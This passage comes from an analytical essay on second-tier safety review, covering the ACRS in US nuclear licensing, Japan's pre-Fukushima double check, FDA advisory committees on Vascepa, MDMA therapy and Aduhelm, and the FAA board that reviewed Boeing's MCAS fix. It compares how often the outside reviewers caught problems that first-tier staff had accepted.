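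Engineers already knew about this kind of accident in ordinary reactors, and NuScale cites an older NRC safety issue about it. The NRC staff reviewed the design chapter by chapter. The ACRS began the same way, then also examined a few subjects that cut across chapters, including boron dilution. This may have helped, because the danger depended on how the emergency cooling, the chemistry and the physics of the core interacted.

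The company's own records suggest the committee made a difference. According to an NRC file, NuScale wrote up the problem internally in February 2020, after it was noted at ACRS meetings that diluted water could collect in the downcomer. The company then changed its emergency cooling system. Lu (2020), in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, says it did so to address the committee's comments. Lu was an NRC engineer who thought the changes were inadequate and formally dissented from the staff's approval of them.

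In July 2020 the committee concluded that NuScale could build and operate the reactor without undue risk, but it listed several unfinished matters. One was how operators would recover safely once diluted water had collected. World Nuclear News also reported the staff's reply, which acknowledged the committee's request to look again. In October, committee member March-Leuba recommended ways to evaluate the remaining risk (*Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, 2020).

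NuScale made further changes for a more powerful version of the reactor, which it submitted in 2022. Bowen and colleagues report that the changes settled the ACRS's concerns and that the committee recommended approval. The ACRS probably deserves credit for getting the company to take the problem seriously. It is less certain that the committee corrected the staff, who had not finished their evaluation when members first raised the problem. By July 2020 the staff had accepted the revised design, and the committee left part of the problem for later instead of opposing approval.

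### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident, the worst at an American commercial reactor, followed a warning that had reached the ACRS. In 1977 Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority and a part-time consultant to the committee, studied very small leaks in reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox. He found that the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure, could look high while the core was losing water. Operators might then turn off the emergency pumps, believing the reactor had too much water.

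Jesse Ebersole, a committee member who had also worked at the Tennessee Valley Authority, informally gave Michelson's analysis to a member of the NRC staff. He also drew on it for questions about a plant proposed in Oregon. In January 1978 NRC staff circulated an internal note with a similar warning about the pressurizer but did not send it to operating plants. Babcock & Wilcox received Michelson's analysis that spring.

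On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pressurizer level rose, so the operators cut back the emergency water, and about half of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there had also cut back the water, but the reactor was at low power and they noticed the open valve in time.

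The ACRS had reviewed the Three Mile Island reactor before it was licensed, as the law required. Nobody had formally asked the committee about Michelson's concern, but it could raise issues on its own initiative, as it had with pressure vessels in 1965. It issued no public warning to operating plants, so neither the staff nor the companies had to respond to one. The analysis was instead passed from person to person, which made it much easier to neglect.

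The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, noted that ACRS members worked part-time, had a very small staff, and relied heavily on NRC staff to follow up their concerns. Its 1979 report recommended keeping the ACRS, giving it more staff for independent analysis, and requiring the NRC to respond formally to its submissions. The report also proposed that the ACRS no longer have to review every application, so that it could choose where to spend its time. Michelson's warning supports this proposal, since the ACRS had reviewed the plant but had not pursued the fault.

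### The hole at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse came close to a serious accident again in 2002. The year before, inspectors at other plants had found cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could wait. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the spring refueling shutdown. The NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then let it run until mid-February.

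When workers finally inspected the vessel, they found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel. A stainless steel lining roughly three-eighths of an inch thick was holding back the reactor's water. The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the delay. The office also found that the NRC had in effect required absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, rejected the criticism of the staff's decision.

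If the inspector general was right, the staff directly accommodated FirstEnergy by agreeing to a delayed inspection. The ACRS had discussed nozzle cracking across the industry in 2001 and had supported the staff's request for information. But the law did not require the staff to send the agreement to the committee, because a delayed inspection is not an application for a construction permit or an operating license. The staff seems not to have formally referred it, and the committee's advice before the discovery concerned nozzle cracking in general. Davis-Besse is therefore better evidence of a gap in the committee's reach than of poor judgment by its members.

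A referral might not have revealed the hole. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the vessel and past inspections, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. A committee that read the same false statements might have agreed to the delay. It would have done better to ask for the photographs from earlier inspections or to insist that someone look at the vessel.

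### Two readings of Palisades

The Palisades plant in Michigan closed in May 2022, and its owner later decided to restart it. No American nuclear plant had restarted after closing for good. Inspectors found signs of cracking in more than a thousand steam generator tubes. In July 2025 the NRC approved the main license changes needed for a restart. The ACRS held a public meeting on September 3, where callers from Michigan raised concerns. It then reported that the restart plan was sound.

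Bowen and colleagues present this as an example of the committee at work. Members discussed the tubes in front of the people the outcome would affect. They noted that conditions specific to Palisades might have made the cracking worse, advised the staff on how to deal with it, and said they would keep watching the plant during its restart and early operation.

A skeptic could point out that the NRC had already granted the main approvals, and the owner had spent heavily on the restart, before the committee met. The committee then endorsed what the staff and the company wanted to do. Opponents of the restart had a chance to speak, but they did not change the conclusion.

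Both readings fit the public record. As the skeptic says, the timing gave the committee little leverage, but the plan may simply have been sound. Tube inspections over the next several years would be better evidence. If cracks grow much faster than the staff predicted, it will matter whether the committee's advice had prepared the NRC for faster growth.

### Japan's double check

Japan made second review a regular part of reactor licensing. It created a Nuclear Safety Commission in 1978, after a radiation leak on the nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu* had damaged public trust. From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency reviewed each application to build a reactor, and the commission then checked the agency's review, an arrangement the Japanese called the double check. The agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so an outside check made sense.

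On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician. In July 2012 the inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. It found that the industry had captured its regulators, and its criticism of them extended to the Nuclear Safety Commission, the second-tier reviewer.

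The commission had written some of the weak rules itself. In its 1990 design guide, it told companies that they did not need to plan for a long loss of all AC power, because they could expect to restore it quickly. One of its working groups reconsidered the subject soon afterward and asked power companies to help write the reasons for leaving the guide unchanged. Haruki Madarame, the commission's chairman at the time of the accident, told the inquiry that the guides were flawed and that Japan had spent its time finding excuses for not doing more.

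In 2006 the commission issued a stricter earthquake guide that also covered tsunamis, and the agency told companies to reassess their existing plants. The inquiry found that TEPCO had privately postponed finishing this work until 2016, and that the agency had allowed the delay. Once a plant was running, the commission depended on the agency to make companies act.

The government licensed all six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi between 1966 and 1972, before the commission existed, so the accident does not show that the double check missed a fault in an application. The second tier failed more broadly by sharing the first tier's belief that a long blackout would not happen. Because it wrote the guides, it passed that belief on to every reviewer who used them. The ACRS had recommended waterproofing emergency power at Malibu almost half a century before the accident, so Japanese reviewers could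 have found the idea abroad.

In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with a single Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the ministry. The government evidently thought making the first reviewer independent mattered more than keeping a second one.

### How much weight the cases can bear

The American cases look less like a list of victories once we ask what the staff had already accepted.

| Case | Had the staff accepted the point? | Who raised it? | What followed? |
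|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi, 1956 | No, their judgment came after the committee's | Committee members | Conditional permit, then the 1957 law |
| Piqua and Connecticut Yankee | Unclear | The committee | Stronger containment; safer control rods |
| Pressure vessels, 1965 | Yes, in relying on the existing code | Committee members | Stricter manufacturing and inspection |
| Core melt, 1966 | Yes, they had approved both plants | Committee members | Better emergency cooling; delayed publicity |
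| Steam generator tubes, 2001 | Yes | An NRC engineer | An action plan and years of further study |
| NuScale | Not when members first raised it | Committee members, then an NRC engineer | Design changes |
| Three Mile Island | Partly; an internal note went no further | A committee consultant | No warning to plants before the accident |
| Davis-Besse, 2001 | Yes, they agreed to the delay | Nobody, until the inspection | Discovery of the hole |

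The core-melt case is the best evidence that a second tier can catch staff who have accepted too little. The person who saw a problem often came from outside the committee's regular membership or from a lower level of the staff. Hopenfeld worked for the NRC, and Michelson was an engineer at a power company. The committee helped when it gave such people a formal hearing, but it failed at Three Mile Island when it left a warning in informal channels.

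We can't tell from these cases how often the committee succeeds. The favorable examples come mostly from its admirers, who chose cases with clear results. The November 2004 letter about steam generator tubes is numbered 2103, which suggests that the committee had by then produced more than two thousand reports. Even if every likely catch described here is genuine, they are a tiny and carefully selected share of its work.

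It is also hard to know what would have happened without the committee. As reactors grew, the AEC's staff might have demanded better emergency cooling a year or two after 1966, and NuScale or the NRC might have found the boron problem before anyone built a reactor. Catching a problem earlier is worth less than catching one that everyone else would have missed. But even a short delay could have mattered at Dresden and Indian Point, because adding a cooling system to a design is far cheaper than adding it to a finished plant.

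The misses have the opposite bias. We know about Michelson's analysis because a later accident matched it. Engineers must have sent the NRC and the committee many other warnings about leaks, valves and misleading instruments that no accident bore out, and in 1977 his may not have looked more urgent than the rest.

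## Drug cases: committees that reopened agreements between the FDA and companies

A drug company can negotiate with FDA staff over the design of the trial that will decide whether its product goes on sale, and get the agreement in writing. This gives the company a say in more than the owner of Davis-Besse had when it negotiated with NRC staff over the date of one inspection. An advisory committee usually sees the trial only after it has finished, when the company has spent its money and the staff have committed themselves. Committees voted against what the staff and the company had worked out together in the cases of a fish-oil capsule, MDMA therapy and an Alzheimer's drug. The FDA followed the committee in the first two cases and overrode it in the third.

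### What a special protocol assessment settles

Congress created special protocol assessments in 1997. According to the FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), a guide for companies, the company normally meets with the agency first, then submits a complete trial plan with specific questions. Staff aim to answer within 45 days. A drug trial that has already begun does not qualify. An AI developer and an evaluator make a similar agreement when they settle on a set of tests before the model is ready.

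The agreement covers the features that determine whether a trial can count as good evidence: who may enroll, what dose they take, what the researchers will measure and how they will analyze it. It does not cover every detail, and it does not guarantee that one trial will be enough or that the FDA will approve the drug if the trial succeeds.

Once the trial starts, the FDA can change the agreement in only two ways. The company can consent in writing, or the director of the reviewing division can decide that a "substantial scientific issue" essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness has come to light since testing began. The FDA gives four main examples:

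- New data cast doubt on whether the agreed measure matters to patients.
- A safety problem emerges with the drug or its class.
- Doctors change how they diagnose or treat the disease.
- The company gave the FDA false information or left out relevant facts.

A company that departs from the agreed plan also loses its protection. If the FDA withdraws for any other reason, it must explain why and offer a meeting, and the company can appeal. The FDA Law Blog post *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* points out that the agency can withdraw even if the company runs the trial as planned and meets every goal.

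The FDA's drug center made more than 1,000 of these agreements with companies from 1997 through 2016 and withdrew fewer than 1 percent of them. Companies are disappointed more often than that figure suggests, because the FDA can refuse to approve a drug while leaving the agreement in place.

The FDA division that signed the agreement normally decides whether to withdraw it, so correcting a mistake usually falls to the people who made it. The FDA can ask an advisory committee about a trial's design before signing, but it does so only occasionally and generally in private.

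### Amarin's fish-oil drug

Vascepa is a purified fish-oil capsule made by Amarin. The FDA approved it in July 2012 for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, who are treated mainly to prevent inflammation of the pancreas. Amarin also wanted to reach a much larger group, people who already took statins and whose triglycerides were only moderately high. It tested Vascepa on them in a trial called ANCHOR, under an agreement with the FDA known as a special protocol assessment. In 2011 Amarin announced that the drug had lowered their triglycerides over 12 weeks, which made the trial a success under the terms of the agreement.

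However, lower triglycerides help these patients only if they lead to fewer heart attacks and strokes, which ANCHOR was not designed to measure. After ANCHOR began, three large trials tested niacin or fibrates, which also lower triglycerides, in patients on statins, and none found a cardiovascular benefit. FDA staff cited all three trials when they took Vascepa to an advisory committee on October 16, 2013.

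The committee voted 9 to 2 against approving the wider use before the end of REDUCE-IT, a much larger Amarin trial that was counting heart attacks and strokes. By then REDUCE-IT had enrolled more than 6,000 of an eventual 8,000 patients, the medical journal NEJM reported. Later that month the FDA withdrew the ANCHOR agreement, as BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* describes. Amarin's shares fell 16 percent in after-hours trading when the company disclosed the withdrawal on October 29, according to Citeline's *RESCINDED*.

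Camargo's *Examining the Amarin VASCEPA Saga* (2015) summarizes the FDA's reasoning that there was no longer enough evidence to treat a fall in triglycerides as a stand-in for lower cardiovascular risk in these patients. This closely fits the first of the agency's four examples.

Amarin thought the FDA had changed the rules after the company had done what their agreement required. Its chief executive, Joseph Zakrzewski, was frustrated that committee members acknowledged the company "did everything that's been asked of it" and still voted no, according to *Amarin Corporation* (2013), a blog post. Amarin also objected to the question the FDA asked, which was whether to approve Vascepa before REDUCE-IT finished. It believed the committee would have voted for the drug if asked about the use described in the agreement.

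The wording did invite members to wait, but whether to wait was what they had to decide, since only a trial like REDUCE-IT could show whether the drug prevented heart attacks. Amarin had a stronger complaint about timing, because two of the three discouraging trials had ended or reported by the middle of 2011, yet the FDA left the agreement in place until after the 2013 vote. An earlier warning would have come too late to save the cost of ANCHOR, but it could have spared Amarin from filing an application and planning for a bigger market. In its 2018 guide, the FDA committed to telling companies about such decisions as early as possible.

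Amarin appealed without success, and the FDA formally refused the wider use in April 2015. The company then sued for the right to tell doctors about the ANCHOR results, won a preliminary ruling that August and settled the next year. The FDA could have compromised by letting Vascepa's label summarize the ANCHOR results without endorsing the wider use. It had let the label of an older fish-oil drug, Lovaza, summarize a trial in similar patients, as agency official Curtis Rosebraugh noted in a declaration for the lawsuit.

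The results of REDUCE-IT came out in 2018. Over about five years, 17 percent of patients on Vascepa had a heart attack, stroke or other serious cardiovascular event, compared with 22 percent on the placebo. In November 2019 the committee considered the drug again and voted 16 to 0 in favor, though some members still had doubts. RAPS's *FDA advisory committee votes unanimously in favor* reports that Connie Newman of New York University wondered whether the mineral oil in the placebo had harmed the people who took it, which would make Vascepa look better than it was. The FDA approved Vascepa to reduce cardiovascular risk that December.

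Amarin was right that its drug helped, and during the delay some patients probably had a heart attack or stroke that Vascepa would have prevented. But the benefit in REDUCE-IT did not depend much on how far a patient's triglycerides fell, so the committee was right that ANCHOR had measured the wrong thing. If REDUCE-IT had failed like the three trials before it, approval in 2013 would have put many people on a useless drug. Approval might also have led patients to leave REDUCE-IT, where half were taking a placebo, and ask their doctors for Vascepa.

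### Lykos's MDMA therapy

With Amarin, new science undermined a reasonable agreement. FDA staff knew about the main weakness in the Lykos agreement before they signed it.

Lykos Therapeutics, which grew out of the nonprofit Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), wanted to treat post-traumatic stress disorder with three sessions of MDMA (ecstasy) combined with psychotherapy. This treatment is hard to test against a placebo because people can tell when they have taken MDMA. Patients who know they received the drug may expect to improve and report that they have, while those who realize they received the placebo may be disappointed and report that they haven't.

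According to the FDA's briefing paper for the committee (FDA, 2024), staff suggested in 2016 that the comparison group receive niacin or a low dose of MDMA, so that those patients would feel something too. The company replied that low doses had made a few earlier patients more anxious and that niacin could worsen symptoms. It preferred an inactive placebo.

In March 2017, FDA staff declined to sign the agreement because of other parts of the plan. They accepted the company's approach to the placebo, though they wrote that "we continue to have concerns regarding the adequacy of the blind." As a safeguard, independent raters who did not know which treatment patients had received would assess them by video. The FDA signed a revised agreement on July 28, 2017.

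The FDA staff identified a weakness, proposed two remedies, heard the company's objections and signed the agreement without either remedy. This is probably about as close as the public record will come to documenting staff accommodating a company. The staff may have been right that no better design was practical. But the video raters could do little about the weakness, because they had to rely on what patients told them.

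The company's two main trials, with 91 and 104 participants, both succeeded. In a survey at the end of the second trial, about 90 percent of people on MDMA and 75 percent of those on placebo correctly guessed what they had taken.

On June 4, 2024, the committee voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show MDMA was effective, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks, according to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024). Many of those voting no said that patients' guesses and expectations about their treatment made the results hard to interpret. The two who voted yes on effectiveness shared this concern but thought the improvement was too large to dismiss. Some members wanted a trial with four groups, giving MDMA or placebo with or without therapy, because nobody had separated the effect of the drug from that of the therapy.

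Thirty-two people or groups spoke in the open hearing, including the consumer group Public Citizen, which pointed out that the company had rejected both of the FDA's suggestions for a better comparison. The hearing also seems to have influenced the agency's decision. When the FDA (2024) refused to approve the drug on August 8, it cited public comments about the conduct of the trials. It recommended that the company hire outsiders to audit every study record and check recordings of the treatment sessions for unreported harms. This audit would be much like the back-checks in Gujarat, except that the company would choose the auditor.

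The FDA gave three reasons for refusing approval. They differ in how much warning the company had.

| The FDA's reason in 2024 | What the FDA had said earlier |
|---|---|
| The trials did not record euphoria and other "favorable" effects, which help show the risk of abuse and how long patients are impaired | In 2017 it told the company to document adverse events associated with potential abuse |
| The company had not shown that the benefit lasted beyond the 18-week trials | In 2022 it raised concerns about the company's plan for a follow-up study |
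| About 40 percent of participants had used MDMA before, so they may not have been typical and may have expected to benefit | It had accepted trial plans that allowed earlier MDMA use |

Only the last of these reopened something the FDA had agreed to. Lykos said that nearly 30 percent of patients in its earlier trials had used MDMA, and that the agency knew this before the company settled who could enroll, according to the law firm Phillips Lytle (2024). The FDA replied in its letter that a 40 percent rate of earlier use was far above the 16 to 21 percent it found in a national survey of people with moderate or severe mental illness. The FDA had a good scientific point, but in 2017 it could have asked for a cap on participants who had used MDMA before.

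Lykos caused the first problem itself. Its plan for the second trial defined an adverse event as any medical occurrence, but its training slides and safety manual told staff not to count positive effects. FDA inspectors also found unreported adverse events at at least two sites. *Unpacking FDA's MDMA Rejection Letter and the Road Ahead for Lykos*, in the trade publication Psychedelic Alpha, reports that people who said they knew about these events called them trivial.

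Critics of the refusal tend not to separate the three reasons for it. MAPS's *Statement on FDA's Public Release of Complete Response Letter for MDMA-assisted Therapy* (2025) accused the agency of having "moved the goalposts" on blinding. Prachi Mehta and Melissa Wasserman argue nearly the opposite in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Psychedelics and FDA Approval*, saying that the FDA had already identified many of the fatal flaws and offered solutions. Mehta and Wasserman are right about adverse events and follow-up, but MAPS has a fair point about the placebo. In its letter, the FDA advised Lykos to consider a low-dose MDMA group in its next trial, an idea the company had talked the agency out of in 2016.

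The committee's contribution is harder to determine. FDA staff had listed most of the problems in their briefing paper, but they also wrote that patients appeared to have had rapid, meaningful and lasting improvement, so a reader could have finished the paper expecting approval. The lopsided votes against approval made it much easier for the FDA to refuse and left Lykos much less able to blame one stubborn reviewer.

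Lykos first asked the FDA to reconsider, then accepted that it would need another large trial (Fierce Biotech, *Lykos accepts FDA's view that reviving rejected MDMA therapy's fortunes requires fresh phase 3 trial*). But in August 2026 the company, now called Resilient Pharmaceuticals, was reported to have resubmitted its application without one (MAPS, 2026). The FDA had published its final guidance on psychedelic trials a month earlier, and its officials described the approach as flexible (RAPS, 2026). If the agency approves the therapy based on the old trials, the committee's doubts about blinding will remain unanswered unless the company has addressed them in some other way.

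### Aduhelm

FDA staff had negotiated with Amarin and Lykos over how to run a trial. They worked out with Biogen how to interpret two trials that had already ended.

Biogen tested aducanumab, later sold as Aduhelm, in two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Once later data were included, EMERGE patients on the high dose had declined 22 percent less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo.

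Biogen took the new analysis to the FDA. They met in June 2019 and then began working together to find out why the trials had produced different results. Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neuroscience office, was closely involved. Investigators for two House committees later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the agency and the company in the twelve months from July 2019.

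This relationship produced the joint briefing paper, whose main text was strongly favorable to EMERGE and treated ENGAGE largely as a result to explain away. In a separate review attached to the paper, Tristan Massie, the FDA statistician who reviewed the trials, argued that the two trials contradicted each other, that explanations found after the fact could not resolve the contradiction, and that Biogen needed to run another trial. Committee members therefore received the agency's most important criticism as an appendix to a document that the company had helped write.

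They found it anyway. On November 6, 2020, the eleven voting members answered four questions.

| The FDA's question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed without ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a small earlier trial provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
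| Considering everything, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

In its first question, the FDA asked members to ignore the failed trial, and eight still answered no. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the panel, compared Biogen's analysis to shooting at a barn and then painting a target around the holes.

The FDA's statisticians continued to oppose approval. After deliberating through the spring of 2021, the agency's leaders settled on accelerated approval, with the removal of amyloid as the indirect sign of benefit. Dunn had told the committee at the November meeting that the FDA was not using amyloid in this way. The agency approved Aduhelm on June 7, 2021, and required Biogen to run another trial to confirm that the drug helped patients.

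Three members of the committee resigned within days. One was Aaron Kesselheim, the Harvard professor who has studied the FDA's use of committees. He called the decision probably the worst drug approval in recent American history. Another, the neurologist David Knopman, had not taken part in the vote because he had worked on the trials. In July the FDA narrowed the drug's label from everyone with Alzheimer's to people in the early stages. Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner, asked the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services to look into the staff's contacts with Biogen.

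In *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, published in December 2022, the House committees called the FDA's review "rife with irregularities". Their investigators found that the FDA had not kept proper records of some contacts, and that the joint paper did not adequately represent the disagreement among the agency's staff. They also found that the agency had considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route after about three weeks of review.

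The FDA defended the approval and its contacts with Biogen. It said that dealing frequently with companies was part of its job, and its internal review had found these contacts appropriate. This is a reasonable defense of the meetings, since two trials with opposite results needed a lot of analysis, Biogen had the data, and patients had no treatment that slowed the disease. But it doesn't explain why the agency wrote its assessment together with the company when its own statistician disagreed.

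On the approval itself, the FDA argued that the committee had judged whether the trials proved a benefit to patients, which is not the test for accelerated approval. That is true, but the agency could have called the committee back to apply the right test.

Later research has partly supported the FDA's judgment that removing amyloid was likely to help patients. Lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, slowed patients' decline by 27 percent in a large trial, and the FDA gave it full approval in July 2023. This makes it more plausible that Aduhelm helped some people, but it does not settle the question, because Aduhelm also removed amyloid in ENGAGE, where patients did not benefit.

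We will probably never know whether Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, works. In 2022, Medicare, the government's insurance program for older Americans, largely limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and few people ever took it. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the confirmatory trial. It said it wanted to put its money into other Alzheimer's treatments and that its decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness.

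### Did the committees change the rules?

In all three cases, someone at the FDA had noticed the weakness before the committee met. Staff brought up the failed trials of niacin and fibrates, they had worried about the MDMA placebo since 2016, and Massie had written a long dissent. The committees added a public judgment from people who had not taken part in the negotiations. That judgment was enough to block approval when the FDA's leaders were already inclined to refuse it, but a ten-to-nothing vote against approval did not stop them when they wanted to grant it.

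The committees' later votes are good evidence that they are predictable, although companies and investors often conclude from these cases that committees are unpredictable and punish firms for following an agreed plan. The panel that rejected the wider use of Vascepa by 9 to 2 said it wanted to see the results of the REDUCE-IT trial, and it voted 16 to 0 in favor after the trial succeeded. The panel that rejected Aduhelm endorsed lecanemab by 6 to 0 in June 2023, after a trial had shown a benefit. Membership had changed between votes, so the consistency did not come from a few people with fixed views. A company could have predicted these votes fairly well by asking whether anyone had yet shown that patients got better.

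Amarin kept its side of its agreement with the FDA and lost the agreement anyway. Lykos only partly kept its side, because its training materials departed from its own plan. Biogen itself departed from the original plan. It had stopped its trials under a rule set in advance, then asked the FDA to accept an interpretation devised later. The committee defended the original plan against both the company and the agency.

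These are also three of the most famous disputes in recent drug regulation, so they are weak evidence about the typical company with an agreement. The FDA and its committees agree most of the time. A proper test would cover all 1,000 or so agreements and count the companies that ran the trial as planned, met its goals and then lost a committee vote over a feature the FDA had approved. If the number were large, companies would have good reason to stop trusting the agreements, and they might stop asking the FDA for advice that improves their trials.

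Even so, the agreements should not be unbreakable. A company that loses one has wasted money, but if the FDA had to honor a bad one, patients would take a drug that might not work. The law lets the agency withdraw for new scientific reasons, but not just because it regrets the agreement. The FDA had such a reason in Amarin's case, but changing its mind about the MDMA placebo would not qualify, since the staff knew about the problem when they signed. The FDA could still refuse to approve the drug because the evidence as a whole was too weak, so the law protects companies less than it seems to.

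Bringing the committee in earlier would be fairer. If outside experts had seen the MDMA plan in 2017, they might well have insisted on a low-dose comparison group, and Lykos would have known of that requirement before it enrolled anyone. An early meeting would not have helped Amarin, because the discouraging results arrived after its trial began. The FDA would also need different members for the second meeting, because experts who had approved a trial's design would be as committed to it as the staff.

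## Aircraft and medical devices, where private bodies do much of the first review

FDA staff write their own review of a drug, though they may agree too readily with the company. In aviation, the manufacturer's employees do much of the first-tier review on the FAA's behalf. In Europe, makers of high-risk medical devices choose and pay the company that reviews them. A second-tier body in either system has to check the work of people who get their income from the firms under review.

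### Delegation and the 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to check every calculation and test for a new airliner, so it delegates some of this work. Under Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees, who can determine on the agency's behalf whether parts of a design comply with the regulations. FAA engineers supervise the unit and keep some decisions for themselves. Elias notes that Congress has encouraged the agency to delegate.

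These employees know the aircraft better than outsiders do, and delegation frees FAA engineers to concentrate on unfamiliar features. But an engineer who delays her own employer's airplane may damage her career, so she has more to gain from accommodating the company than a civil servant does. The Transportation Department's inspector general found cases at Boeing in which an engineer worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA, according to a Reuters story in Aviación al Día.

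Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them differently, which changed how the airplane handled. To make it handle like those earlier models, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the airplane's two sensors at a time.

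Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would fully counteract it with the switches that adjust the stabilizer. On that assumption, its engineers and test pilots judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during flight testing in 2016 without sending the FAA's certification engineers a revised safety assessment. Faulty sensors repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

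The official inquiries differed on how far to blame the certification process. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete, integrated function, and that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently. In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended delegation, found that the FAA had followed its procedures, and doubted that certifying the MAX as an entirely new type would have made it safer. The House transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been grossly inadequate.

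The inspector general's July 2020 report found that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS, and raised questions about undue pressure on Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf (Claims Journal, 2020). A later report found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA still did not supervise those employees thoroughly (Insurance Journal, 2021).

These verdicts are mostly compatible, because staff can follow every step of a process and still miss a danger if the process lets the company decide what to tell them.

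Managers may have caused some of the accommodation. In a letter to the FAA, Senator Charles Grassley cited an investigation in which several career officials documented managers overruling the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request.

### The board that reviewed the repair

The FAA convened its Technical Advisory Board on MCAS only after both crashes, so the board could not have stopped the original design. Its job was to evaluate Boeing's fix before the MAX flew again.

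The final report, the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), lists twelve members: eight from the FAA, two from the Volpe Center (a research center that, like the FAA, is part of the Department of Transportation), one from NASA and one from the Air Force. They included test pilots, specialists in software and flight controls, and Janeen Kochan, a psychologist and former airline captain who had studied how pilots react to unexpected events. Her expertise was especially relevant because Boeing had misjudged how pilots would react.

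The FAA asked the board to do five things:

- Review the safety data on MCAS, including what investigators had learned from the crashes.
- Check Boeing's approach to meeting the regulations.
- Confirm that Boeing had dealt with known software problems.
- Judge whether ordinary airline pilots could manage the ways the new system might fail.
- Review the training.

From May 2019 to October 2020, board members studied Boeing's analyses and flew the new software in Boeing's engineering simulator. They worked separately from the FAA office that oversees Boeing and reached their findings before that office had finished reviewing the data. This made it harder for the board to copy the first tier's conclusions. But both groups depended on Boeing for most of their evidence, so anything the company left out could have misled both.

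The board found the redesign safe and compliant, provided that Boeing and the FAA completed eleven actions first, which they did. Its main concerns were gaps in Boeing's analysis and unclear instructions for pilots.

| What the board noticed | What followed |
|---|---|
| Boeing had not formally analyzed how failures of the spoilers (panels on the wings) might combine with failures of MCAS and the stabilizer controls | Boeing wrote a fuller explanation of how its analyses covered such combinations |
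| Draft diagrams of how small failures could add up to a large one used inconsistent probabilities | Boeing submitted a final version |
| Nobody had analyzed the root causes of two earlier design errors | Boeing supplied the analyses |
| The pilots' handbook did not list disagreement between the two sensors as a sign of unreliable airspeed | Boeing added it |
| The handbook did not make clear that a speed trim warning could also mean MCAS had failed | Boeing changed the procedure |

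Eight more actions could be completed later, and four of them were still open when the MAX returned to service. One was to give the warnings about airspeed and sensor disagreement a suitable priority, so that pilots would know what to do first during a busy takeoff.

The redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors' readings and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can activate only once each time the airplane enters a steep angle, whereas the old version could activate again five seconds after each correction by the pilot. The redesign also limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that pilots can still control the nose with the elevator, the hinged surface at the tail.

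Boeing developed these changes, so the board deserves credit mainly for testing them. The board's pilots also tested the repeated activation that the crews had faced. They found that controlling the nose took considerable attention and constant use of the switches, which contradicted Boeing's original assumption. By 2019, everyone knew where to look because of the two crashes, but the same test might have exposed the danger in 2016 if a reviewer had known enough to ask for it.

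FAA engineers in the first tier, not the board, found the most serious new problem. In simulator tests for the office that oversees Boeing, two very unlikely failures in a flight computer's processor and memory pushed the nose down in a way the office considered unacceptable. Boeing reclassified these failures as catastrophic and made the airplane's two flight computers monitor each other. The board had examined the software in May 2019 and found nothing wrong with how the companies had developed it, but had assumed that the system's requirements were complete. The board later checked the repair.

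The board was also no stricter than the first tier about training. It agreed with the FAA's training evaluators that pilots needed only computer-based lessons on the redesign. The final requirements added a session in a full flight simulator, which the board then reviewed and accepted.

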